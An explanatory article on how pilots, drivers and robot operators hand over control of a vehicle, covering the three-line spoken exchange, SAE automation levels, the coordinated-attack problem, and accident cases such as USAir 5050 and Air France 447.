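# Positive exchange of control in robot and vehicle takeovers

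## What is a positive exchange of controls?

A positive exchange of controls is a fixed spoken routine by which one pilot hands control of an aircraft to another. The pilot taking over says that they have the controls, and the pilot giving them up confirms it, so both know who is flying. Flight instructors teach the routine to beginners, and airlines and air forces use versions of it. Uncertainty about who is in control can also arise outside aviation, whenever two parties can steer one machine, such as a car's software and the person behind the wheel, two control stations on a ship, or a robot and its distant operator.

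In a typical training aircraft, the instructor and the student each have a full set of flight controls, and both sets work all the time. The aircraft's motion doesn't show who is flying, so the two can easily have different beliefs about who is. If each thinks the other is flying, there is a gap during which nobody is. If both think they are flying, there is an overlap, and they may push against each other. The US regulator, quoted in the magazine Aviation Safety, describes the result as "fighting each pilot's inputs during a critical stage of flight".

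One person can also be flying while the other is mistaken about who it is, which is harder to notice. A student may believe they are landing the aircraft while the instructor is making most of the inputs on the second stick. This does no harm until the instructor lets go. If there is an autopilot, it may be the one flying, and then both people can be wrong.

### The three lines

The standard civilian text is *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program*, Advisory Circular 61-115, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, issued on 10 March 1995. The FAA's stated reason was that misunderstandings about who had control, particularly between students and instructors, had led to "numerous accidents". The circular is advisory, but the FAA "strongly recommended" the procedure.

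An instructor who has demonstrated a turn and wants the student to try one says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers at once, "I have the flight controls." The instructor then repeats, "You have the flight controls." The FAA also recommends a visual check during the exchange that the other person has hold of the controls. To give the aircraft back, the student starts the same exchange with the roles reversed.

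The exchange therefore consists of an offer, an acceptance and a confirmation, and if any of these messages is lost, the two pilots can have different ideas about who is flying. To avoid a moment when no one is flying, the FAA adds a rule that a student who wants to give up the aircraft must stay on the controls and keep flying until the instructor says, "I have the flight controls."

Much of the circular covers preparation. Instructor and student should go over the three-line exchange in the preflight briefing, and examiners should do the same with candidates before a flying test. The FAA wanted students to learn the habit early, partly because a student who has it is more likely to let go promptly when told to.

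Letting go promptly matters because the instructor can take the controls without waiting for an offer or consent. Instructors should guard the controls at all times and, when necessary, take them and calmly announce, "I have the flight controls." The FAA's reason is that anxious students can be "incredibly strong", and an instructor who has to wrestle one for the stick may not have full control of the aircraft. The instructor's announcement is a deliberate exception to the three steps, for when a conversation would take too long.

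An earlier edition of the FAA's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* superseded the circular. The current edition contains the procedure almost unchanged, with "learner" in place of "student".

### Why the Navy insists on one word

Military flight training is stricter about vocabulary. In the U.S. Navy's *T-34C Contact*, a manual for students on a propeller-driven training aircraft, either pilot may start a transfer, but the exchange must use the word "controls", and "it", "aircraft" and "command" are forbidden as substitutes. The Navy's stated reason is that a naval pilot will fly with many others of varied background, so all of them should transfer the controls the same way in every type of aircraft.

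The manual doesn't give a separate reason for forbidding each word, but most of the reasons are easy to guess. "I've got it" could mean that the speaker is taking the controls, or that they have spotted the aircraft somebody just pointed out. The title of AOPA's *I've got it, you've got it, who's got it?*, a training tip from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, refers to this kind of confusion. "Command" already has another meaning in a cockpit. SPHAIR's *Change of Controls*, a lesson in a Swiss pilot-training course, explains that the pilot in command has the final say over the flight, while the pilot flying handles the controls. Handing over the controls therefore doesn't change who is in command.

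The US Air Force requires "aircraft", which is harder to fault. In its *AETCMAN11-248* (2016), a manual for the T-6 trainer, the giver says, "You have the aircraft," and the receiver says, "I have the aircraft." The Air Force forbids "it" and "jet" because a listener can mishear or misunderstand them. Two services therefore teach the same habit with different nouns, and the Air Force prohibits the noun the other service uses. The choice of noun probably matters less than everyone in the cockpit having learned the same one, and a pilot who changed services would have to unlearn the old one.

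The services also differ in their use of touch. In the Air Force, the receiver noticeably shakes the stick while speaking, and the giver must never let go before that shake. Pilots in the T-6 sit one behind the other and see little of each other, so the FAA's visual check is hard to do, and a shake the giver can feel is a sensible replacement.

The U.S. Navy, by contrast, teaches students not to treat touch alone as a transfer of control. A student who feels a bump on the stick should keep flying until told otherwise. The Navy's *T-6A Contact* states a stricter rule, that control has not transferred unless the two pilots complete the three-way exchange. Even if the student feels the instructor's hand on the stick, helping in the last moments of a landing, the student is still flying.

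Read literally, the Navy's rule has the student let go of the controls about a second before the exchange is formally complete. When the instructor takes the aircraft, the student answers "You have the controls" and lets go, and the instructor speaks the closing line only after that. In practice the risk seems slight, because the instructor has already claimed the aircraft.

Under the U.S. Navy's *VT-6 Expanded NATOPS Briefing Guide* (2023), which a training squadron uses before flights, a pilot who is unsure who has the controls is to maintain control and check. In that squadron, any crew member may simply take the controls to avoid a collision. If the intercom fails, crews use "shake to take, pump to pass". In the U.S. Air Force's version, the giver pushes the rudder pedals back and forth, the receiver shakes the stick hard, and the giver raises both hands where the other pilot can see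 them.

### Terms for the same problem outside the cockpit

Engineers who write about cars and robots have no such agreed vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the most widely used classification of driving automation, avoids the phrase "the driver has control" because "control" has too many technical, legal and popular meanings to use without qualification. A narrower term is "control authority", the power, at a given moment, to have the machine carry out one's commands. A person can be legally responsible for a vehicle, or have a hand on its steering wheel, without having control authority.

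A takeover happens when a person takes control from automation or from another person, and the handover is the giving up of control in that same event. Researchers have often failed to distinguish the two. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and found that some used the words as synonyms and others used "take-over" for the whole transition. They proposed treating takeover and handover as parallel processes, and distinguishing the "initiator", who requests the change, from the "receiver", who gets the request.

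The term "receiver" can confuse readers from aviation, because in a positive exchange the receiver is whoever ends up with control. When a flight instructor announces "I have the flight controls", the student is the receiver in Maggi and colleagues' sense, even though the student is giving up control of the aircraft.

Some takeovers begin with a takeover request, a system's signal that a person must assume control. SAE calls this a request to intervene. Other takeovers begin with an override, in which somebody acts on the controls without asking or waiting for a reply. A flight instructor's emergency takeover is close to an override, except that the instructor announces it.

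Teleoperation is a person's direct control of a machine from a distance. SAE International also avoids this word, because writers define it inconsistently, and distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time. A remote assistant might tell a stopped car that the object ahead is an empty bag and it can proceed, but the car's own system still does all the driving.

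SAE's classification has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Levels 1 and 2, a driver must watch the road throughout and step in without being prompted. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, and a fallback user need not watch the road but must be ready to drive when the system issues a takeover request. From Level 4 upwards, the system can bring the vehicle to a safe state by itself, so no one has to be ready to take over.

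One car may offer features at several levels of automation, which makes mode confusion possible. This error has no close equivalent between two pilots in a simple trainer. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as an operating state in which a system has a given set of behaviours, goals and priorities. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode is active, and so about who is doing what. A driver who thinks a Level 3 feature is on when only Level 2 is engaged will look away from the road, even though the system is not fully monitoring it.

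### Having control and being fit to use it

A perfect exchange settles who is flying. It doesn't settle whether that person is awake, well placed to act, or any good at it.

In an example from the Navy squadron's briefing guide, a pilot in cloud can lose all sense of which way is up while still knowing that they have the controls. The U.S. Navy advises that the pilot may sometimes choose to stay on the controls and concentrate on the instruments. In severe cases the other pilot takes over, even though neither is confused about who has control. Similarly, a Level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep in the driver's seat is still the fallback user, because SAE International assigns that role by the system's design and not by how well anyone performs it.

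Researchers also treat the two problems as distinct. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on supervising groups of drones, names two main failures when control changes hands. In the first, operators have drifted out of the loop and can't intervene in time. In the second, called mode error, the system doesn't behave as they expect.

The distinction affects how to read almost any experiment on takeovers. If drivers steer badly for ten seconds after taking the wheel, that is evidence about their fitness but little evidence of whether they knew they were driving. Response time is a poor guide too. Maggi and colleagues cite Zeeb and colleagues, who argued that response times don't represent the quality of a takeover. A spoken confirmation could in principle improve fitness by forcing the new controller to pay attention for a moment, but that would be a separate benefit needing its own evidence.

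### What the routine takes for granted

The pilots' exchange works under fairly favorable conditions. Both parties are people who have trained in it, or at least briefed it before the flight. They speak the same language and use the same word for what they are handing over. Their intercom nearly always works, and they can signal with the stick and pedals when it doesn't. They also usually have the few seconds it takes to say three short sentences. The exchange assumes that only one person holds control at a time, a principle the U.S. Air Force states explicitly.

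Most of this changes when a machine takes one of the seats, and training is the clearest example. A machine has only the habits its designers built in, so it won't notice a puzzled silence and ask who is flying unless somebody programmed it to. The person may be no better prepared. A student pilot gets a briefing before the flight, while SAE International expects a car's buyer to learn what a feature can do, and what to do when it fails, from sources such as the owner's manual.

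A person and a machine also lack the shared language that two pilots have. The machine signals with lights, sounds and text, and it often has to infer the person's answer from a sensor. In most of the studies that Maggi and colleagues reviewed, the driver's intervention counted once steering or braking passed a set threshold. In the basic sequence they describe, the automation then switches off, so a push on the wheel is enough to take control. Navy students learn not to treat a push on the stick as a transfer of control, which is possible because they can wait for the other pilot to say the words.

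A machine can also change modes without anyone proposing it. According to *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, a user's command, a preset condition or something in the environment can trigger a mode change. The paper therefore recommends clear notice of each change and a permanently visible indication of the current mode. These measures are useful, but they provide only the first line of the exchange, because the machine receives no confirmation that the person has taken in what the display shows.

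Of the assumptions behind the exchange, the time available varies most. The rule that the giver keeps flying until the other has claimed control works only while the giver can keep flying. A student who wants to give up the aircraft can nearly always hold it level for another five seconds while the instructor finishes a radio call. An automated car, however, may request a takeover because it is about to leave the conditions it can handle, or because a part has failed. SAE International defines Level 3 so that the request comes early enough for an appropriate response, but that definition describes what the design should achieve.

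Control can also be shared instead of passing entirely from one party to the other. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used a driving simulator to compare traded control with haptic shared control, in which driver and automation steer together and the driver feels the automation's inputs. In an exploratory analysis, shared control gave drivers a stronger sense of having sufficient control, understanding the vehicle and working together with it. In a training cockpit, this arrangement would count as a permanent overlap in control, although here the driver is supposed to know about the overlap and the automation is designed for it. The study still recommends a clear allocation of authority between driver and machine.

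## What does each step of the exchange achieve, and what can it not guarantee?

One pilot learns something about the other from each line of the exchange. In the table below, the giver starts with the controls and the receiver should end up with them.

| Message that arrives | What the giver now knows | What the receiver now knows | Mistake it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | Only that they made an offer, since the receiver may not have heard it | The giver wants them to fly | The receiver doesn't realise that they are supposed to fly |
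| Acceptance | The receiver heard the offer and is taking the controls | Only that they accepted, since the giver may not have heard | The giver lets go when the receiver hasn't taken over (a gap) |
| Confirmation | Nothing new, and the receiver may not have heard the confirmation | The giver heard the acceptance and should have let go | The receiver thinks the giver has let go when they haven't (an overlap) |

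Whoever spoke last is always unsure whether the other person heard.

When the exchange is a single message, the way it can fail depends on who sends it. If a giver announces the transfer and lets go, but the receiver doesn't hear, no one has control. If a flight instructor announces a takeover and grabs the stick, a student who doesn't hear may still be flying too. Having the receiver accept the giver's offer protects against a gap in control, because the giver can wait for the reply before letting go. The receiver still can't tell whether the giver heard that reply.

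### What happens when messages go missing

Suppose each message has an independent 5% chance of not arriving (an illustrative figure), and nobody repeats a message. The receiver takes control on hearing the offer, and the giver lets go on hearing the acceptance.

The receiver sends an acceptance only if the offer arrives, so the chance that an exchange fails at the acceptance is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. The chance that it fails at the confirmation is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.51%. All three messages arrive 85.74% of the time. The last column of the next table shows what happens with the same losses if the giver releases control after speaking the offer, without waiting for a reply.

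| First message to go missing | Chance | Giver lets go on hearing the acceptance | Giver lets go on speaking the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | 5% | No transfer, and the giver keeps flying | Gap |
| Acceptance | 4.75% | Overlap | Correct transfer, but the giver is unsure |
| Confirmation | 4.51% | Correct transfer, but the receiver is unsure | Correct transfer, but the receiver is unsure |
| None | 85.74% | Complete exchange | Complete exchange |

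A giver who waits for the acceptance before letting go never leaves a gap in control, whichever message is lost. Letting go before the acceptance arrives gives a correct transfer more often, 95% of the time against 90.25%, but leaves nobody flying in the other 5%.

It would also be a mistake for the receiver to wait for the confirmation before taking hold. The giver has let go by then, so in every exchange nobody would have control for the short time it took the giver to speak the last line. In the 4.51% of exchanges where that line didn't arrive, nobody would have control until somebody noticed.

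In this example, the confirmation is useful because the receiver can learn from its absence, though it doesn't change who is flying. Once the receiver has accepted, there is a 5% chance of an overlap, which they can't detect without a confirmation step. If they hear the confirmation, the chance falls to zero. If they expect one and hear nothing, it rises to about 51% (4.75 out of 9.26), so they have good reason to ask.

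Silence isn't a good reason for the receiver to let go. In 49% of those silences, the giver has already let go, so a receiver who also let go would create the gap in control that the exchange is meant to prevent. The Navy squadron's rule that an unsure pilot should maintain control and check is right here.

Repeating the offer helps a lot if the losses are independent. An offer and its reply both get through 90.25% of the time. If the giver repeats the offer after each silence and the receiver answers every offer they hear, the chance that the giver has heard no acceptance is just under 1% after two attempts and under 0.1% after three.

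Real losses are often not independent. A dead intercom would stop the repeats as well as the original. If it's dead in both directions, a giver who waits for an acceptance keeps flying. If only the receiver's microphone has failed, every offer leads to an overlap.

The example also leaves out messages that arrive but are misunderstood. A giver who mistakes an ambiguous "I've got it" for an acceptance will let go and leave a gap in control. Waiting for an acceptance therefore prevents gaps only if the giver never mistakes something else for one, which is the best argument for fixed wording.

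### When is an overlap the safer error?

The FAA's rule that a student keeps flying until the instructor claims the controls in effect accepts a moment when both are flying to avoid one when neither is. This seems right for ordinary handovers, because an aircraft near the ground can get into serious trouble within seconds if nobody is flying it. Two pilots trying to hold the same approach will mostly make similar inputs, and each may feel the other's hand on the stick.

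Overlaps get dangerous when the two people try to move the controls in different ways. In a stall, when the wings have lost much of their lift, a frightened student may pull the stick back while the instructor needs to push it forward. The instructor still has to take over without waiting for a reply, but should then make sure the student has let go.

For some machines, the preference should be reversed. If a slow robot stops safely whenever commands stop arriving, a gap in control only causes a delay, but two operators moving it in different directions could injure somebody. The giver should then let go before offering control, and the receiver should take over only after hearing the offer. If the offer doesn't arrive, the robot stands still. The choice depends on how long the machine is safe with nobody controlling it and how much harm conflicting commands can do.

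A car taking a bend at speed is a hard case because it can't tolerate much of either error. An exchange that ruled out both would be useful.

### Why no number of acknowledgements is enough

No exchange can make both sides certain that they agree on who has control if messages can go missing. A fourth line would let the giver know that the confirmation had arrived, but the receiver wouldn't know whether the fourth line had, and so on. Computer scientists call this the coordinated attack problem. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026), Jim Gray formalised it in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable.

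*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) presents the problem as a story about two generals whose divisions are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley below. If both divisions attack at the same time they will win, but if only one attacks it will lose, so neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. Each trip takes an hour, and the enemy may capture the messenger. On this night, the messenger gets through every time. The question is how long the generals need to arrange an attack.

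If messages can be lost, the two generals can never arrange an attack with a guarantee that neither will attack alone. Suppose that some plan did work. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so the other general must attack even if it didn't. The last message was therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes every other message in turn, until the second general is supposed to join an attack that they have never heard of.

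The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that generals following a correct plan would need common knowledge of the attack at the moment they attacked, and that each delivered message can add at most one level. In the cockpit, the offer lets the receiver know about the transfer. After the acceptance, the giver knows that the receiver knows. After the confirmation, the receiver knows that the giver knows that the receiver knows. These three messages give three levels, and no finite number of messages would produce common knowledge.

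A handover that must never leave a gap or an overlap in control has the same structure as the coordinated attack problem. The giver must let go if and only if the receiver takes over, just as each general must attack if and only if the other does. Allowing a delay between the two actions doesn't help. Halpern and Moses show that no plan that can lead to an attack guarantees that if one general attacks, the other eventually will. Designers can rule out either gaps or overlaps, but must accept some risk of the other.

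Halpern and Moses point out that, given suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive, the generals can have a plan that makes it very likely the second will join the first's attack. For instance, the first general could send three messengers and attack regardless, and the second could attack if any of them arrived. If each messenger had an independent 5% chance of capture, the first general would attack alone about once in 8,000 times.

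The odds are much worse if an opponent chooses which messages to stop. Varghese and Lynch devised an algorithm for this case, which Lehnherr and Rajsbaum analyse. One side picks a random number from 1 to R, where R is the number of rounds of messages, and includes it in what it sends. Each side then acts only if it has received the number and its level of knowledge about the plan is at least that high. The two sides' levels never differ by more than one, so they disagree only if their levels differ and the number equals the higher one. The chance of this is at most 1 in R, and Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. With ten rounds, the worst-case chance of disagreement is still 10%, so extra messages help far more against random static than against deliberate jamming.

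Strictly speaking, common knowledge also requires everyone to acquire it at the same instant. Halpern and Moses accept the odd consequence that people never gain common knowledge of anything new, even from an announcement to a whole room, because they can't be certain they all took it in simultaneously. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2023) proposes a looser definition, based on what each person knows when they themselves send or receive the message. By this definition, even a note sent by carrier pigeon can become common knowledge if pigeons always arrive.

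I think the looser definition is closer to what pilots need. They can tolerate the receiver taking hold a second before the giver lets go, a short overlap that happens even when every message arrives. But they can't be sure that the message will arrive at all, and the new definition doesn't help with that.

### How much confirmation do people need?

The exchange is still useful because pilots, unlike the generals, don't need certainty before they act. People in ordinary conversation also settle for less than certainty. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the process by which people establish that they have understood each other "grounding". People look for enough evidence that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

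In their account, a contribution to a conversation has two halves, the speaker saying something and the listener giving evidence of having understood it. A listener may not notice that anyone spoke, may notice without catching the words, may catch the words without understanding them, or may understand. The message-loss example covers only the simplest of these failures.

If every acknowledgement needed its own acknowledgement, no conversation would ever end. Clark and Brennan explain that some evidence of understanding doesn't need a separate reply. A sensible answer to a question, for example, shows that the other person understood and also moves the conversation on. Continued attention works similarly. In one of their examples, a speaker gives part of a book's identification number, the listener repeats it, the speaker says yes, and the listener says thank you. The first three turns have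 the same structure as the pilots' exchange. The pilots' next relevant step is usually to fly the manoeuvre they have just discussed.

People ask for stronger evidence that they have been understood when mistakes would be serious or exact words matter. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, according to a study that Clark and Brennan cite. This repetition, called a readback, lets the sender check what the receiver heard. The pilots' acceptance is slightly different because the receiver has to change "you" to "I". That may be better evidence of understanding than an exact echo, although a pilot who has said it many times could probably do it without thinking.

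The medium also affects how easily people can check with each other. Two people sitting side by side can look, nod and point with almost no effort. On the telephone they can't see each other, and when they type, even "okay" takes effort and may interrupt the other person. A remote operator therefore has fewer easy ways of checking than an instructor does, and may need more formal ones.

### Hearing the offer and using the controls

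A reply can show that somebody heard an offer of control without showing that they are now in control. For example, the radio replies "roger" and "wilco" don't mean that the speaker has already acted. According to the FAA definitions quoted in Touring Machine Company's *Roger and Wilco*, "roger" means only that the speaker received the last transmission, while "wilco" means that they received it, understood it and will comply.

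Computer networks have the same problem. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message to the destination computer. This was never very helpful to programs that used the network, because the computer could fail after the message arrived but before anything acted on it. A useful acknowledgement would report whether the receiving program had done what the message asked, and only that program could send one.

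The receiving pilot accepts by reporting that they have the controls, which is better than saying "roger". But a pilot can say this while still reaching for the stick, or with a hand on the wrong lever. The FAA's visual check and the Air Force's shake of the stick provide separate evidence that the receiver has control. The shake is stronger evidence because the giver can feel the receiver moving the controls. Steady flight afterwards is much weaker evidence, since a well-trimmed aircraft will fly level for a while with nobody touching the controls.

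With a remote machine, an acknowledgement may come from the radio link, the software that controls whose commands the machine accepts, or the person who is supposed to take over. The link's acknowledgement shows only that a message arrived. The software's reply can show that the new operator has control authority, but the operator may not have noticed. The operator's reply shows that they noticed, but the software may still be rejecting their commands. To confirm the transfer, the operator handing over needs evidence that the new operator has authority and is aware of it. The most direct evidence is a small, harmless command from the new operator that the machine visibly carries out.

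## Has the exchange prevented confusion between pilots?

The exchange has probably prevented confusion between pilots, but the evidence is indirect and doesn't show how much. When the FAA recommended the exchange in 1995, it cited "incident/accident statistics" and numerous accidents but gave no figures for either. It also did not compare accident rates before and after pilots adopted the procedure.

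The FAA cites no trial that directly tests whether the exchange prevents confusion between pilots, and the American, French and Australian accident investigations most relevant to the question don't contain one either. Such a trial wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could teach half the crews the three lines and let the rest hand over control in their own words. They could then distract each crew during a transfer in a simulator, freeze the simulator, and ask each pilot separately who is flying.

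Counts of incident reports in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which US pilots file confidentially, would be a weaker substitute. Reporting is voluntary, so the counts depend partly on how willing pilots are to report, and nobody reports a transfer that went well.

### What "got the steering" meant on USAir 5050

On 20 September 1989, a USAir Boeing 737 ran off the end of a wet runway at LaGuardia Airport in New York and into the water. Two of its 57 passengers died. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *USAir, Inc., Boeing 737-400, LaGuardia Airport, Flushing, New York, September 20, 1989*, a person or object had accidentally moved the rudder trim knob before the flight, and the crew hadn't noticed. As a result, the aircraft pulled to the left while accelerating.

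The first officer was flying, with his feet on the rudder pedals. The captain was helping to steer with the tiller, a separate control that turns the nosewheel. The captain spoke about the steering twice during the takeoff, and the pilots later gave different accounts of what he had meant.

| | Captain's account | First officer's account |
|---|---|---|
| First remark | The captain was taking over the steering | The captain was taking over the steering |
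| Second remark, "got the steering" on the recording | "You've got the steering", which handed it back | "I've got the steering", which confirmed that the captain had it |
| Who should steer next | The first officer | The captain |

The first officer replied "Watch it then" or "okay" (the NTSB gives both versions) and eased his foot off the right pedal. Less than three seconds after the captain's remark, the aircraft swerved left. The NTSB concluded that both pilots had been trying to steer at one point in the takeoff and that neither was steering at another.

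The captain said that he had handed the steering back and that he had then tried to stop the drift with the pedals and the tiller, which is hard to reconcile. The flight data contradict his account of the pedals, since the rudder never moved more than one degree to the right in the four and a half seconds after he spoke. The tiller was little use by then, because the aircraft was already travelling at 106 knots. In a simulator, nosewheel steering alone couldn't overcome a large rudder deflection above 64 knots on a wet runway.

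This exchange of control failed because the pronoun was missing or inaudible, and the reply didn't supply it. "Okay" could answer either "You've got the steering" or "I've got the steering". Using the FAA's wording, a first officer who thought the captain was taking over would have answered, "You have the flight controls." A captain who thought he had just handed them over would have known immediately that something was wrong, though the pilots would still have had only a second or two to sort it out.

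The NTSB also thought the word "steering" might have left the first officer unsure whether the captain was taking charge of the whole takeoff or only of its direction. The standard exchange avoids this confusion by transferring all the flight controls together, so it has no wording for the split the captain was attempting. The NTSB thought the captain should have taken full control as soon as the first officer was in difficulty.

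About five seconds after "got the steering", the captain abandoned the takeoff with the words "Let's take it back then". USAir's procedures called for the word "reject", and the first officer expected to continue the takeoff until he saw the captain pull back the throttles. Since the captain didn't use the standard word for abandoning a takeoff, he might not have used a standard phrase for transferring control either.

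Confusion over the steering was only one of the problems. The NTSB's probable cause was that the captain neither rejected the takeoff in time nor took enough control to continue it. The NTSB calculated that even after the swerve, he could have stopped on the runway if he had braked hard sooner.

### How Airbus sidesticks combine two pilots' commands

On a 737, both pilots' controls are linked and move together. Most modern Airbus airliners instead have two small, unlinked sidesticks, one on the outer side of each pilot. When one pilot moves a stick, the other stays still, so neither pilot can feel or easily see what the other is doing.

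If both pilots move their sticks, the flight computers add the two commands. The computers limit the total to what one stick could command at full deflection, according to the documentation of FlyByWire, a project that recreates an Airbus for home flight simulators. Two pilots who each pull halfway back get a full nose-up command. If one pulls fully back while the other pushes fully forward, the commands cancel out and the aircraft behaves as if nobody had touched either stick.

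Each stick also has a priority button. A pilot who presses it takes control immediately, and the computers ignore the other stick. Holding it down for about half a minute locks the other stick out until someone cancels the lock with a priority button. This is an override, since it works without an offer or a reply.

According to FlyByWire's *Warning Panel*, when one pilot takes priority, a red arrow lights up in front of the pilot losing authority, and a voice announces "PRIORITY LEFT" or "PRIORITY RIGHT". If both pilots move their sticks and neither has taken priority, two green lights flash and the voice announces "DUAL INPUT".

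These warnings serve some of the purposes of a spoken exchange. The priority announcement addresses the most likely mistake after an override, in which the other pilot keeps trying to fly with a stick that no longer works. "DUAL INPUT" alerts the pilots that both are using their sticks, but they must still decide which of them should let go. Neither warning can show that nobody is flying. In normal flight, an Airbus roughly holds its path when nobody touches the sticks, so two idle sticks may mean that one pilot is happy with the path or that each thinks the other is flying.

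### Control changes hands on Air France 447

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigator BEA, describes several transfers of control in the last four and a half minutes of the flight. When the trouble started, the captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls. The less experienced co-pilot, in the right seat, was the pilot flying.

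Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The announcement seems to have worked, since BEA found that the two men's division of tasks was initially well defined, with one flying and the other dealing with the failure. Although the crew knew who was flying, he flew badly. He raised the nose, and within a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could safely fly.

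Ninety-two seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the pilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority. The pilot flying took it back almost immediately, without saying anything, and carried on. BEA notes that neither pilot made a callout when he took priority. The left-seat pilot had spoken just before the first change, but the pilot flying did not say he accepted it, so the two had not agreed on either change.

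The recorders show that about two minutes later, both pilots were moving their sticks at once. The pilot flying then said, "go ahead you have the controls," about 40 seconds before the end of the recording. The offer ordinarily comes before the other pilot starts flying, but this one came when both were already flying.

A proper exchange probably would not have saved the aircraft. The wings had stalled, and none of the three pilots recognised it. BEA thought that by the time the captain had returned and the aircraft was falling through 31,500 feet, only an extremely purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered. The first change of priority came a little earlier, and the pilot who made it had already told his colleague several times to descend. If he had kept control, he might have lowered the nose, but he later told the captain that he didn't understand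 what was happening either.

BEA also describes an unspoken change in who was leading. The captain had left without formally naming the pilot flying as his relief. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced pilot, in the left seat, took the lead, although nobody had explicitly transferred command to him. The standard exchange wouldn't have settled who was in charge, because it doesn't transfer command.

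### Do linked controls prevent overlaps?

A weakness of the Airbus design is that neither pilot can feel the other's stick. But pilots have also opposed each other's inputs for long periods on aircraft with linked controls.

On 5 April 2022, an Air France Boeing 777 was approaching Paris in low cloud. FlightGlobal reported that the crew had switched off the autopilot at 1,670 feet and that the first officer, who was flying, became worried about the bank angle. It was only about six degrees, and investigators found no fault in the flight controls. He broke off the landing and pulled the nose up. The captain, surprised by how quickly the nose was rising, pushed to lower it.

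According to BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France*, both pilots worked the controls at the same time for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, they worked them against each other so hard that the linkage between their control columns separated. They regained control of the flight path and landed from a second approach.

The linkage between the two pilots' controls is designed to separate so that a jam on one side doesn't block the other. On the 777, this happens when the opposing forces differ by about 23 kilograms, according to BEA's *Dual inputs*. Until the forces drop and the two sides reconnect, the aircraft follows the average of the two pilots' commands. The pilots of an ATR 72, a smaller propeller aircraft, can't reconnect its controls in flight. Once the controls have separated, each pilot moves the part of the elevator (the tail surface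 that raises and lowers the nose) on their own side, and the two parts can work against each other.

In February 2014, a Virgin Australia ATR 72 was descending to Sydney when a change in the wind pushed its airspeed up towards the limit. The first officer was raising the nose to slow down. To keep the aircraft below the limit, the captain took hold of the controls and pulled as well. The ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, found that the captain hadn't immediately followed the procedure for taking over. The first officer didn't know that the captain was also pulling, and pushed the nose down. The opposing inputs separated the two pilots' controls, overstressed the aircraft and badly damaged its tail. A cabin crew member was injured.

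Two pilots with linked controls can both be flying without realising it. A pilot who feels resistance may well think it comes from turbulence or the aircraft itself. If the captain had announced that he was taking over, the first officer would at least have known where the extra force came from.

Announcing a takeover doesn't always stop both pilots from flying at once, though. In April 2022, an Air Tahiti ATR 72 met a sudden change of wind just before landing, and the captain joined the first officer on the controls for about ten seconds. According to BEA, both pilots were still on the controls after the captain called out that he was taking over, which is the first step of an exchange.

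BEA notes that on aircraft with linked controls like these, such callouts are the only protection against dual inputs, since there is generally no warning light or voice alert. It calls this protection "fragile in dynamic and stressful situations". In all three incidents, the captain had been monitoring and intervened to counter what he believed was an imminent danger. BEA classes these interventions as instinctive, and a person acting on instinct is unlikely to start with a set phrase.

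### How common are overlaps in the air?

After the Paris incident, Air France began checking its flight data for cases in which both pilots had pushed or pulled on the controls for more than a second. For 2022, it found 0.4 cases per 1,000 flights on its 777s. Its Airbus fleet, which has the "DUAL INPUT" warning, had 0.44 reported cases per 1,000 flights.

These figures don't measure how many overlaps came from confusion. On the Boeings, the typical case was a brief correction by the monitoring pilot as the aircraft lifted off or was about to touch down. The airline also reviewed five years of data and found no other case in which the controls had separated. In 2006, Airbus similarly distinguished between accidental touches, small deliberate corrections, and instinctive reactions to something unexpected. It found that the instinctive reactions were larger and lasted longer.

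The warning may make overlaps shorter even though the two rates are similar, because the rates don't measure how long overlaps last. It could hardly prevent an overlap from starting, since it sounds only once both pilots are moving their sticks. BEA also suggests that the warning encourages Airbus crews to report overlaps, while many on other aircraft go unreported.

### What do errors on the radio suggest?

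The closest measurements come from another spoken check, used on air traffic control radio. A controller gives an instruction, the pilot reads it back, and the controller is supposed to correct any mistake. In one US study from the 1990s, researchers examined 49 hours of tape from ten control towers. The tapes contained 8,444 messages from controllers to pilots, and fewer than 1% led to a communication error.

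Studies of tower recordings from that decade found that pilots read back instructions wrongly no more than 1% of the time, and that 40% of the wrong readbacks went uncorrected. A later study of controllers who handle aircraft near airports found that 6% of readbacks were wrong and 92% of those went uncorrected. That is at most 40 uncorrected mistakes per 10,000 readbacks in the earlier studies, and about 550 in the later one. Differences in method may explain much of this gap, so neither figure is a safe estimate of how often the check fails.

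Pilots probably garble "I have the flight controls" much less often than they garble a radio clearance, because the message is easier to repeat. Radio instructions often contain several numbers, and pilots make more mistakes as the instructions get more complex. Other aircraft with similar call signs may also be on the same frequency. When pilots exchange control, they only have to get right which of the two people in the cockpit will be flying.

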